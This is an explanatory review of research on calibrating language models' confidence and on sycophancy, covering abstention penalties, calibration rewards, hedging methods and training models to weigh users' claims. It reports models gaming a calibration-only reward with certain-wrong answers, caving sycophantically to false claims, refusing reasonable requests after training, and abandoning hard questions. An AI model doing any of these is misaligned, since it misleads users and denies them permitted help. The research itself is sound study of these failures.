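An answer with a probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is higher than the threshold t. A model that estimates p accurately should answer when p is above t and abstain when it is below.

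The same group tested this idea on leading models from 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (For questions with no penalty, the researchers used a version that picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

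The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to everything. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three quarters of a model's attempted answers were right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 research, argues that hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) aren't inevitable, because models can abstain. The company's guidelines rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and it doesn't specify how much worse an error is than abstaining, which a scoring rule needs. GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, followed the ranking more closely than o4-mini did. On the same 4,326 questions, o4-mini answered almost everything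 and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. However, o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy alone.

### A reward for accurate confidence

"I don't know" shows only that a model's confidence is below some threshold. A percentage is more useful because each reader can decide how much confidence is enough.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give accurate percentages through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model gives an answer and a confidence, c, and receives

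reward = correctness − (c − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score for a single answer.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

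The last term lowers the reward unless c equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its average reward is then p².

The model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because its highest possible expected score, p², rises with p. If Canberra has an 80% chance of being right and Sydney has 20%, the model can expect at most 0.64 with Canberra and 0.04 with Sydney, even if it is honest about its low confidence in Sydney.

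This reward is closely related to the abstention penalties. An answer can be scored under every threshold from 0% to 100%, and the scores added up. A model that states 60% confidence is treated as answering at thresholds below 60% and abstaining at those above. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, proved that the resulting reward never favours a deliberately wrong answer, for any non-negative weights on the thresholds that give a finite total. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t) and the model states confidence c, the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward Damani and colleagues used.

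### When the reward backfires

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If a developer rewards calibration alone, a model that states its confidence honestly gets an average reward of −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. The model can therefore get the maximum reward, zero, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers.

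Doubling the weight on calibration gives a model an incentive to give up on hard questions. The average reward becomes p(2p − 1), where p is the model's chance of being right, and this is negative when p is between 0% and 50%. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with this reward. On a test in which some of the source text was missing, it got 10% of the hard questions right, compared with 21% for a version trained only to be correct. On easy questions, the figures were 53% and 63%. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of maths problems but barely changed on another. The mathematics can therefore be used to identify risky rewards, but not to predict when training will go wrong.

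Damani and colleagues used the balanced reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would see many questions it had little chance of answering. They tested the trained model on HotpotQA and on six other tests of trivia, science, maths and common sense.

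| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 53 points | 53% | 40 points |
| Trained for correctness only | 63% | 37 points | 54% | 46 points |
| Trained for correctness and calibration | 62% | 3 points | 56% | 21 points |

The model trained only for correctness gave nearly every answer 90–100% confidence, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model trained for calibration used the whole confidence scale. On HotpotQA, its discrimination between right and wrong answers was 69%, and its accuracy was about one percentage point lower than that of the model trained only for correctness.

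It also wrote longer responses, averaging 249 tokens against 92 for the model trained only for correctness, because it included an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer. Without the analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens and calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points. Asking the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

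The improvement varied between models. On HotpotQA, adding the calibration term reduced the error from 38 to 9 points in OLMo 2 7B, but only from 36 to 23 in the newer Qwen3-8B. More recent work builds on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning, before it reaches its answer.

### Putting doubt into words

Chatbots usually answer in sentences, so other researchers train or edit the wording itself. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on its own answers with hedges added:

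1. Sample ten answers to a question.
2. Split each answer into separate claims. (The researchers skipped this step in their experiments, because at least 98% of the answers made a single claim.)
3. For each claim, find the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
4. Choose a hedge that people associate with that share, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% or "certain" for more than 90%.
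5. Have another model work the hedge into the sentence, then fine-tune the original model on the results.

If 60% of the model's other answers are consistent with Sydney, the training example becomes "It is likely that the capital of Australia is Sydney." Nobody needs to know the right answer, because the hedge depends only on how consistently the model answers.

For OLMo 2 13B, the method raised faithfulness, or how well the model's wording matches its internal uncertainty, from 0.52 to 0.78 on a trivia test, with similar gains on two others. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the training data took 15 hours on one high-end chip, and fine-tuning took another 2.5. The fine-tuned model can hedge an answer without generating extra samples.

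Some of the hedges are strange. The scale uses "almost impossible" for 10–20% confidence and "impossible" for anything lower. Those two phrases appeared in 54% of the tuned model's answers on the main test. In one sample, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model answered that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had. Most readers would take that as a denial rather than the weak guess it was, so "I don't know" would be clearer.

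Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and edit its answers afterwards. The version that worked best has four steps:

1. Ask the question 20 times, group the answers by meaning and use the share in the largest group as the confidence.
2. Adjust this figure using the model's record on questions with known answers.
3. Search a list of hedges for the five that readers would associate most closely with the adjusted confidence.
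4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those hedges as a guide.

The adjustment in the second step is

log-odds of adjusted confidence = a × log-odds of original confidence + b

where a and b are numbers fitted to the model's record. Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.8, because the model tends to be wrong more often than its consistency suggests. A confidence of 60% then becomes 40%, and "It's likely that" might become "It's possible that".

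Across three tests, this version reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% on average. Yeh and colleagues also report improvements of up to 66% in what they call faithfulness, but their measure compares the wording with whether the answer was right, so it is closer to a Brier score. Three language models, rather than human readers, judged how sure the answers sounded. The method takes a lot of computation because every question needs 20 answers, a comparison of their meanings and a rewrite.

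Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method, RLMF, in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They first train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The reward depends mainly on how well the scores match the model's agreement with itself, but also on accuracy and calibration. The model also predicts how good that match is. If a response has better scores than the model's other attempts and its prediction was accurate, training gives it more weight. A second model then turns the scores into hedges that suit the audience, so a developer can change the style of hedging without repeating the training.

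The table shows averages over ten tests. *MetaFaith* is the earlier method that only gives the model instructions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| RLMF with rewriting | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

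Even with *MetaFaith*'s instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, though both got far more questions right than the small models. Liu and colleagues used a revised faithfulness score, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Eikema and colleagues. Qwen's 17-point loss of accuracy still suggests that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning can do more damage on a wide range of tasks than on short trivia questions.

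Researchers at OpenAI proposed the abstention penalties, and researchers at Google helped develop RLMF. But all the training experiments used open models with at most 13 billion weights, so they don't show how either company trains its chatbots.

### A model that is consistently wrong

If a model answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning will train it to write "It is certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney." Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to limit misinformation, because a model might consistently repeat a falsehood that appears often in its training text.

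Adjusting confidence to a model's record helps only a little. Suppose 85% of the answers a model gives every time it is asked are right. Yeh and colleagues' method could mark all of them "very likely", which would be well calibrated. But the false answer about Sydney would get the same hedge as the true ones, so readers still couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

The reward used by Damani and colleagues can do better in principle, because it teaches a model to use any sign that an answer is wrong, such as an obscure subject. Such signs seem to exist, since stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than repeated sampling did in the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues. But no reward will teach a model to hedge a false answer alone if nothing distinguishes that answer from the true ones it gives with equal confidence.

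Training for faithfulness can also worsen calibration. In Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF's extra weighting raised faithfulness from 0.77 under ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.84, but the Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26. Liu and colleagues suggest that the right priority depends on the application. A reader deciding whether to believe a claim needs calibration and discrimination more than faithfulness, since a faithful expression of certainty doesn't help if the model is wrong.

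### A model that hedges everything

The combined reward for correctness and calibration discourages a model from sounding unsure all the time. Suppose that half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. If the model states 60% every time, it is perfectly calibrated overall and its average reward is 0.36. If it states 90% for the first half and 30% for the second, its average reward is 0.45. The reward favours confidence that varies with the question, which is consistent with the wide range of percentages that Damani and colleagues observed.

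Faithfulness scores offer less protection, because a model that always sounded half-sure would score 0.75 on the original measure, and the highest score for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in the main comparison by Eikema and colleagues was 0.79. The tuned models did vary their hedges, so they weren't just sounding half-sure every time. But when tuning made OLMo 2 13B's answers less faithful, faithfulness dropped most on questions the model answered consistently, because it sometimes hedged answers it should have stated firmly.

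Penalties for wrong answers can also make models overcautious. If a model can't tell which of its answers are good, a high penalty makes "I don't know" the best response to everything, as the negative scores of the four leading models illustrate. Damani and colleagues add that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting difficult questions during training, and so not learn to solve them.

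Developers can adjust the reward to penalise slight overconfidence more heavily than slight underconfidence, or the reverse. Tan and colleagues designed a range of such rewards, and in most of their experiments the models' confidence shifted in the expected direction. A medical service might accept some underconfidence to avoid dangerous errors, while a service that already hedges too much could penalise underconfidence more heavily.

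### A long answer with strong and weak claims

A single confidence score works for a one-word answer like "Canberra" but not for a biography. If a biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. A warning that the biography "probably contains an error" would be accurate, but it would also make readers doubt the nine claims that are, on average, true. If eight claims were nearly certain and two were guesses, the same warning wouldn't show which two to check.

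Damani and colleagues' method gives one score for the whole answer, and Eikema and colleagues tested theirs only on short answers. RLMF scores each sentence separately, and its faithfulness stayed high on long mathematical solutions. But a single sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one, as in "Canberra, the capital of Australia, was founded in 1931." A hedge at the start would cover both claims. It would be better to hedge only the date, as in "Canberra is the capital of Australia and was founded, I think, in 1931," but that requires a score for each claim.

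Scoring each claim also makes training harder. A person or another model has to separate the claims and check each one against the model's other answers or the facts. An answer may also become tedious to read if every sentence contains a doubtful claim that needs a hedge. Liu and colleagues found that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning repeated phrases and sentence structures, especially in long answers, and their rewriting stage is meant to prevent this.

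### A topic unlike the training data

Calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to other kinds. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 3 points on HotpotQA and 21 on the other tests. The latter is about half the untrained model's error, but it could still badly mislead a user. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

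A model can appear well calibrated on a new topic by coincidence. The version trained only for correctness nearly always stated 85–100% confidence, whatever the subject, so it appeared well calibrated on a common-sense test where it got about 90% of the questions right. Testing a model on subjects of varied difficulty makes such coincidences easier to detect.

Other methods seem to transfer better. When Yeh and colleagues fitted their adjustment on one test and applied it to another, calibration error still fell by 30% to 62% on average, depending on the pair of tests. Liu and colleagues trained RLMF only on trivia, but it scored at least 0.80 for faithfulness on each of the ten tests. Faithfulness may transfer more easily because it requires a model's hedging to match how consistent its answers are, whereas calibration requires its confidence to match how often it is right about a new subject.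 A model can therefore be highly faithful on an unfamiliar topic and still be poorly calibrated.

### The objection that users prefer certainty

Even if this training works, companies may not want to use it. In earlier experiments, people rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice, and the raters whose scores helped train early chatbots tended to mark down expressions of doubt. A company could lose customers if its chatbot hedges and a competitor's always sounds sure.

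Hedging in proportion to uncertainty would leave most easy answers unchanged. A chatbot that is almost always right about capital cities would still state them plainly. Its tone would change mainly on questions where a confident answer is most likely to mislead. This reduces the commercial cost of hedging, though users may miss the confident tone most on difficult questions, where they most need help.

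Better wording may also make hedges more acceptable. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare hedged answers from RLMF and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, and the participants preferred RLMF's 95% to 98% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. Because both sets of answers were hedged, the comparison doesn't show whether people would choose either over a confident answer.

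Kalai and colleagues argue that companies choose training methods partly by their scores on well-known tests, so caution would become an advantage if those tests included stated penalties for wrong answers. This could change which models companies build even if users' tastes stay the same. It would work less well if companies care more about users' ratings than about test scores.

Stated thresholds could also let users choose how sure a model must be before it answers. Someone brainstorming names for a band could ask for the model's best guess, while someone checking a drug dose could ask it to answer only if it is at least 90% sure. The same model could serve both if it followed their thresholds, but the leading models of 2025 were poor at following them.

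## Resisting unsupported claims without refusing correction

Better hedging makes a model's own mistakes less convincing, but it doesn't stop the model from adopting someone else's, such as a user's confident claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that never changed its answers would avoid these errors, but nobody could correct it.

Warranted resistance means keeping an answer when the support for a rival claim is too weak to overturn it, but changing it when the support is adequate. A stubborn model keeps its answer in both cases. One conversation may not be enough to distinguish warranted resistance from stubbornness, because they lead to different behavior only when the rival claim is adequately supported.

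### How far a model should move

Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is A, which means odds of 9. A user says the answer is B, and there is no third option. If such users are right 70% of the time, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of A = 9 × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) = 3.9

The model should fall to 79% and keep A. If such users are right 95% of the time,

odds of A = 9 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 0.47

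and the model should fall to 32% and switch to B. A stubborn model would keep A both times, and a sycophantic one would switch both times. Even in the first case, the stubborn model gets something wrong, because it stays at 90% when it should have become a little less sure.

The user's tone matters in this calculation only as far as it changes the estimate of the user's reliability. If users who say "definitely" are right 75% of the time instead of 70%, the model's confidence in its answer should fall to 75% instead of 79%.

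Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves true. In the 70% case, B will turn out to be right about one time in five. When it does, a model that kept its answer will be wrong without having misjudged the user's claim, and a model that switched to B will have been lucky. Outcomes are still informative over many questions, since weighing claims properly produces more right answers on average.

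Outside such examples, nobody knows the exact figures. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' theorem as a standard for clear cases but do not settle how much weight a model should give to signals like a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise.

### Pleasing the user or weighing a claim

Shapira and colleagues propose that factual sycophancy is a fault in in-context updating, which is generally useful. On this view, the model treats the user's claim as one more piece of information and gives it too much weight. They think this explains factual sycophancy better than the usual account, in which models learn to agree because people rate agreeable answers highly during training.

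One experiment tested how GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 respond to endorsements of wrong answers. The researchers took MMLU-Pro questions that each model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They varied the source of the endorsement, which could be the user ("I believe the answer is"), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts, or a lookup tool that the model itself called.

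The models followed false claims from every kind of source, and followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed users. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Following a source that is right 90% of the time may well be reasonable even when it happens to be wrong, so these results measure responsiveness more than error.

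A model might still agree with users because they will see its answer. To test this, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. They told all the models that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

The models could have ignored these instructions, so the researchers tested them with a small game and a set of comprehension questions. In one version of the game, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user would receive the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience. The results confirmed that the models could identify who would see their answers and act on that information.

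These results count against the idea that a model privately favours the right answer but gives the wrong one to please the reader. They don't rule out a role for approval in training, because a model that learned to agree from people's ratings could keep agreeing when nobody is reading. Telling both groups that only correctness counted may also have discouraged approval-seeking in the condition where it was possible. Users do seem to have some extra influence, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend.

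Yao and colleagues found that firm claims moved models more than tentative ones even before assistant training, so that training can't account for all of the tendency. Training that rewards approval may better explain other kinds of sycophancy, such as praising a bad poem. When Shapira and colleagues weakened factual sycophancy inside two models, flattery and validation didn't consistently decrease.

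### Resisting users and resisting experts

If sycophancy is part of a general tendency to update answers, then models that resist users may also resist better sources. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted answers endorsed by the user and answers endorsed by a credible source. In half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
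|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus is much less sycophantic than Sonnet by the usual measure, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools, many of which would have corrected a mistake. Sonnet followed users far too readily, but it distinguished more sharply between users and credible sources (a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for Opus). Neither model shows warranted resistance, and a developer who looked only at the first column would not see how the models respond to credible corrections.

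Models may differ partly because some hold their first answers more firmly than others. The researchers therefore also compared each model with itself, before and after simple treatments for sycophancy such as an instruction to question the user's claims. The treatments made the models adopt fewer suggestions from both users and credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the leading models and 0.90 for two small open ones).

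To find out whether the two behaviours share machinery, the researchers looked for weights that support sycophancy in the small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight, they estimated what would happen to a sycophantic answer if they set that weight to zero:

predicted change in loss = −weight × slope of the loss

The loss is higher when the model is less likely to give the answer, and the slope is how fast the loss changes as the weight increases. A positive score means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers averaged this score over 512 examples of sycophancy and protected weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

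On new questions with the original wordings, Llama changed its answers in response to users' unsupported claims 38% of the time, down from 57%. The rate also fell with other wordings and on another dataset. Llama's general abilities stayed about the same. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The examples used to choose the weights included no experts or textbooks, but updating in response to claims from these sources also fell. The table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the suggested answer, in log-odds.

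| Model | Claim | Before pruning | After pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answer from a user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong answer from a user | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right answer from a reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

Pruning reduced useful corrections more than it reduced sycophancy in Llama, but the reverse was true in Qwen.

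The researchers also repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, and 30% to 39% of the weights it selected were the same as before. By comparison, the overlap was 70% to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy search with new examples, and about 1% when they based the search on plain factual recall. The two behaviours therefore share some weights but not all, so a treatment might be able to change one without the other.

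### Why one flip rate misleads

Many studies of sycophancy report a flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a challenge. Imagine two models that each get 60 out of 100 questions right and then change 20 answers when users object, so both have a flip rate of 20%. The first changes 4 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 16 wrong ones, so it ends with 72 right. The second changes 16 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 4, so it ends with 48 right.

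Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, replaces the flip rate with two measures. The cave rate is the share of right answers that a model abandons, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it puts right. Together with the model's first accuracy, they give the net effect of a challenge:

change in accuracy = share wrong × correction rate − share right × cave rate

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, initially got 66% of the questions right on a general knowledge test. When challenged, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers (its cave rate) and fixed 43.2% of its wrong ones (its correction rate), which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. On an easier test where it initially got 85% right, the same two rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 5 points, because it would have had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

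The user always challenged the model with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which contains no evidence. The effect of this challenge depended heavily on how much the model could write before its final answer. The table compares replies limited to 96 tokens with replies limited to 1,024.

| Model and test | Cave rate, short | Cave rate, long | Correction rate, short | Correction rate, long | Change in accuracy, short | Change in accuracy, long |
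|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 8.4% | 13.6% | 12.3% | 43.2% | −1.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 13.0% | 12.6% | 21.8% | 43.1% | −2.6 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 3.6% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 49.6% | −0.1 | +3.9 |

When allowed longer replies, the models corrected far more mistakes but abandoned right answers about as often, or somewhat more often. Lee also found that the internal signals that predicted whether a model would correct a wrong answer helped predict whether it would abandon a right one when replies were short, but not when they were long. The two behaviours may therefore be easier to separate in models that can reason before answering. Shapira and colleagues asked for only the letter of the chosen option, so their experiments may overstate the trade-off.

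Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the challenge. Lee read the first answer directly from the probabilities of the four letters, so the reply to the user was the model's first chance to reason about the question.

Lee's measures also can't show whether a model responds to better support, because the challenge never varies. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often small models gave up right answers when a user merely named a wrong one, and how often they corrected wrong answers after seeing a relevant reference note. The note was presented either as a reference or as the user's own view. The reported rates are averages over four tests.

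| Model | Gave up right answers without evidence | Corrected wrong answers, reference note | Corrected wrong answers, same note as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers for no reason more often than they corrected wrong ones with evidence. All four models were less likely to use the evidence when the user presented it. This fits the view that users have no special influence over models, though the user's version began with "I think", and that hedge may also have made the evidence less persuasive.

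A fuller test would vary both the strength of the support and whether the first answer was right. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* covers part of this by separating results according to whether the model's first answer and the user's opinion were correct. Larger models gave up right answers less often but were not consistently better at recovering from their own mistakes, a difference that a single flip rate would have hidden.

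All of these measures count changed answers, so they miss a model whose confidence should have fallen from 90% to 79% but stayed at 90%. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a measure that would detect this. It compares a model's probabilities with those that Bayes' theorem requires and checks whether adding the user's opinion increases the error.

### Making a model harder to move

The simplest remedy is to tell a model not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić tried this on six models and found it unreliable. The instruction made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more, and made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to disagree with them. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this had no measurable effect on whether the model caved to unsupported claims or accepted corrections.

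An instruction that makes a model give in to users less often can also make it less accurate on other questions. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a gentle reminder to check users' claims before agreeing cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in from 57% to 22% on the original wordings. The same reminder lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 57% to 36%, although the questions contained no user opinions.

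Telling a model to be open-minded can instead make it too easy to persuade. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave three older models a position on an ethical dilemma, told them how open-minded to be and showed them a counterargument. Models told to be more open-minded changed their positions more often, whether they moved from the losing side of a human debate to the winning side or the reverse.

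Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it processes the challenge. Lee used steering to cut caving in Qwen3-4B from 6.1% to zero, but corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy didn't improve. Lee then tried steering the model towards keeping its answer only when a second program classified that answer as right. With perfect classification, this would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points. The actual program distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well (its discrimination was 81%), but the gain was at most 0.4 points. Without a reliable way to identify its right answers, a model will have difficulty resisting false challenges while still accepting valid corrections.

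### Considering the opposite claim

Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with counterfactual prompting, in which a model considers what it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. Their measure of sycophancy, called SWAY, uses the same comparison:

SWAY = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards no)

If a model answers yes 60% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, its score is 0.3. A score of zero means the user's leaning has no effect.

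Their prompt includes ten worked examples and takes the model through five questions. The model gives its reaction to the user's suggestion, then what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. Next, it considers which side general knowledge supports and what it would answer if it ignored the user, and then it gives a final answer.

This brought scores close to zero for most of the six models on debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter. It overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored −0.37 when users sounded certain, meaning it answered yes less than half as often when the user was certain the answer was yes as when the user was certain it was no. Gemma 3 4B still leaned towards the answers of users who sounded certain, scoring 0.37.

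To check that the method didn't make a model ignore evidence, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a paragraph of evidence on each of 100 questions. When the user leaned towards yes, the model answered yes about 42% of the time with no evidence, 57–59% with supporting evidence and 28–32% with opposing evidence, so it was clearly still responding to evidence. However, the researchers didn't test the evidence without the five questions, so they couldn't tell whether the method weakened the model's response.

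A target of zero suits debate questions, where a stranger's certainty is poor evidence, but it would be too strict for questions that confident users usually get right.

### Training on good and bad persuasion

Prompts have to be repeated in every conversation, so many researchers have tried training models to resist bad claims instead. If the training examples contain only bad claims, a model can learn to reject everything. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, both now outdated, to refuse illogical requests, such as explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol (they are the same drug). On new requests about cancer drugs, refusals rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama. But after training, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama with only 12. The sample is small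 and the researchers consider this a good balance, but refusing 8 of 20 reasonable requests would frustrate many users.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method with a similar risk. Researchers take a question, add a statement that the user prefers a wrong answer, and train the model to respond as it did to the question alone. The model should ignore a preference offered without evidence, but if it ignored evidence too, it would stop learning from its users.

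In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) describe an early method for training models to do both. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and branched each conversation into alternative replies. A reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer that followed in its branch. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using a balanced mix of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new conversations.

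| Training | Kept right answers | Accepted corrections | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist made the model nearly impossible to correct. It also didn't help the model keep its right answers, perhaps because in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions. Balanced training made the model better at both resisting unsupported claims and accepting correction. It also helped when the model discussed questions with a weaker one. Before training, the pair's accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first, but afterwards the order made little difference.

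In a smaller model with the same training, the decision to switch depended on the probabilities the model itself assigned to the two answers, and how confident the replies sounded made no significant difference. This protects the model from people who sound confident without good reason, but it may also make the model unresponsive to reliable sources. In the example at the start of this section, a model that compared only its own probabilities for A and B would keep A even if the user was right 95% of the time.

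In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to longer conversations. Over three turns, they tried to talk models out of right answers or, when the models were wrong, into right ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97% of its right answers to general knowledge questions and accepted 99% of corrections, so it gave in almost regardless of whether the argument was correct. On safety questions, training on both misleading and corrective persuasion raised the model's accuracy under misleading arguments from 4% to 77%, and the researchers report that it also became more receptive to corrections.

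In that experiment, the true and false arguments both opened by presenting an answer as correct, then cited the same kinds of support, such as statistics or expert endorsements. The model could tell them apart only by what it already knew, so the training rewarded it for reaching the right answer rather than for weighing the support it had been given.

Ma and colleagues used pressure and evidence that looked different from each other, which should make the distinction easier to learn. But training on both together improved both resistance to pressure and correction from evidence in only 9 of 16 combinations of model and test. Training only against pressure was worse. On a fact-checking test, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but corrected wrong ones after seeing evidence about 50 points less often. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before training,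 became more likely to give in to it on all four tests.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of the user's correct suggestions. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how models reason, raised this to between 65% and 80%. But the user always added "I am not sure" to the suggestion, and a low acceptance rate doesn't always mean that a model is stubborn. It may be sensible to reject a hedged claim that comes without reasons, even if the claim is true.

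### Checking what a claim rests on

Weighing claims by their support works only as well as the model can judge that support. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, most models shifted toward an answer nearly as much when a user merely said a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool itself returned it. A model that resists unsupported opinions may therefore still accept the same claim when a user falsely attributes it to a tool, a professor or a source with a 90% accuracy record.

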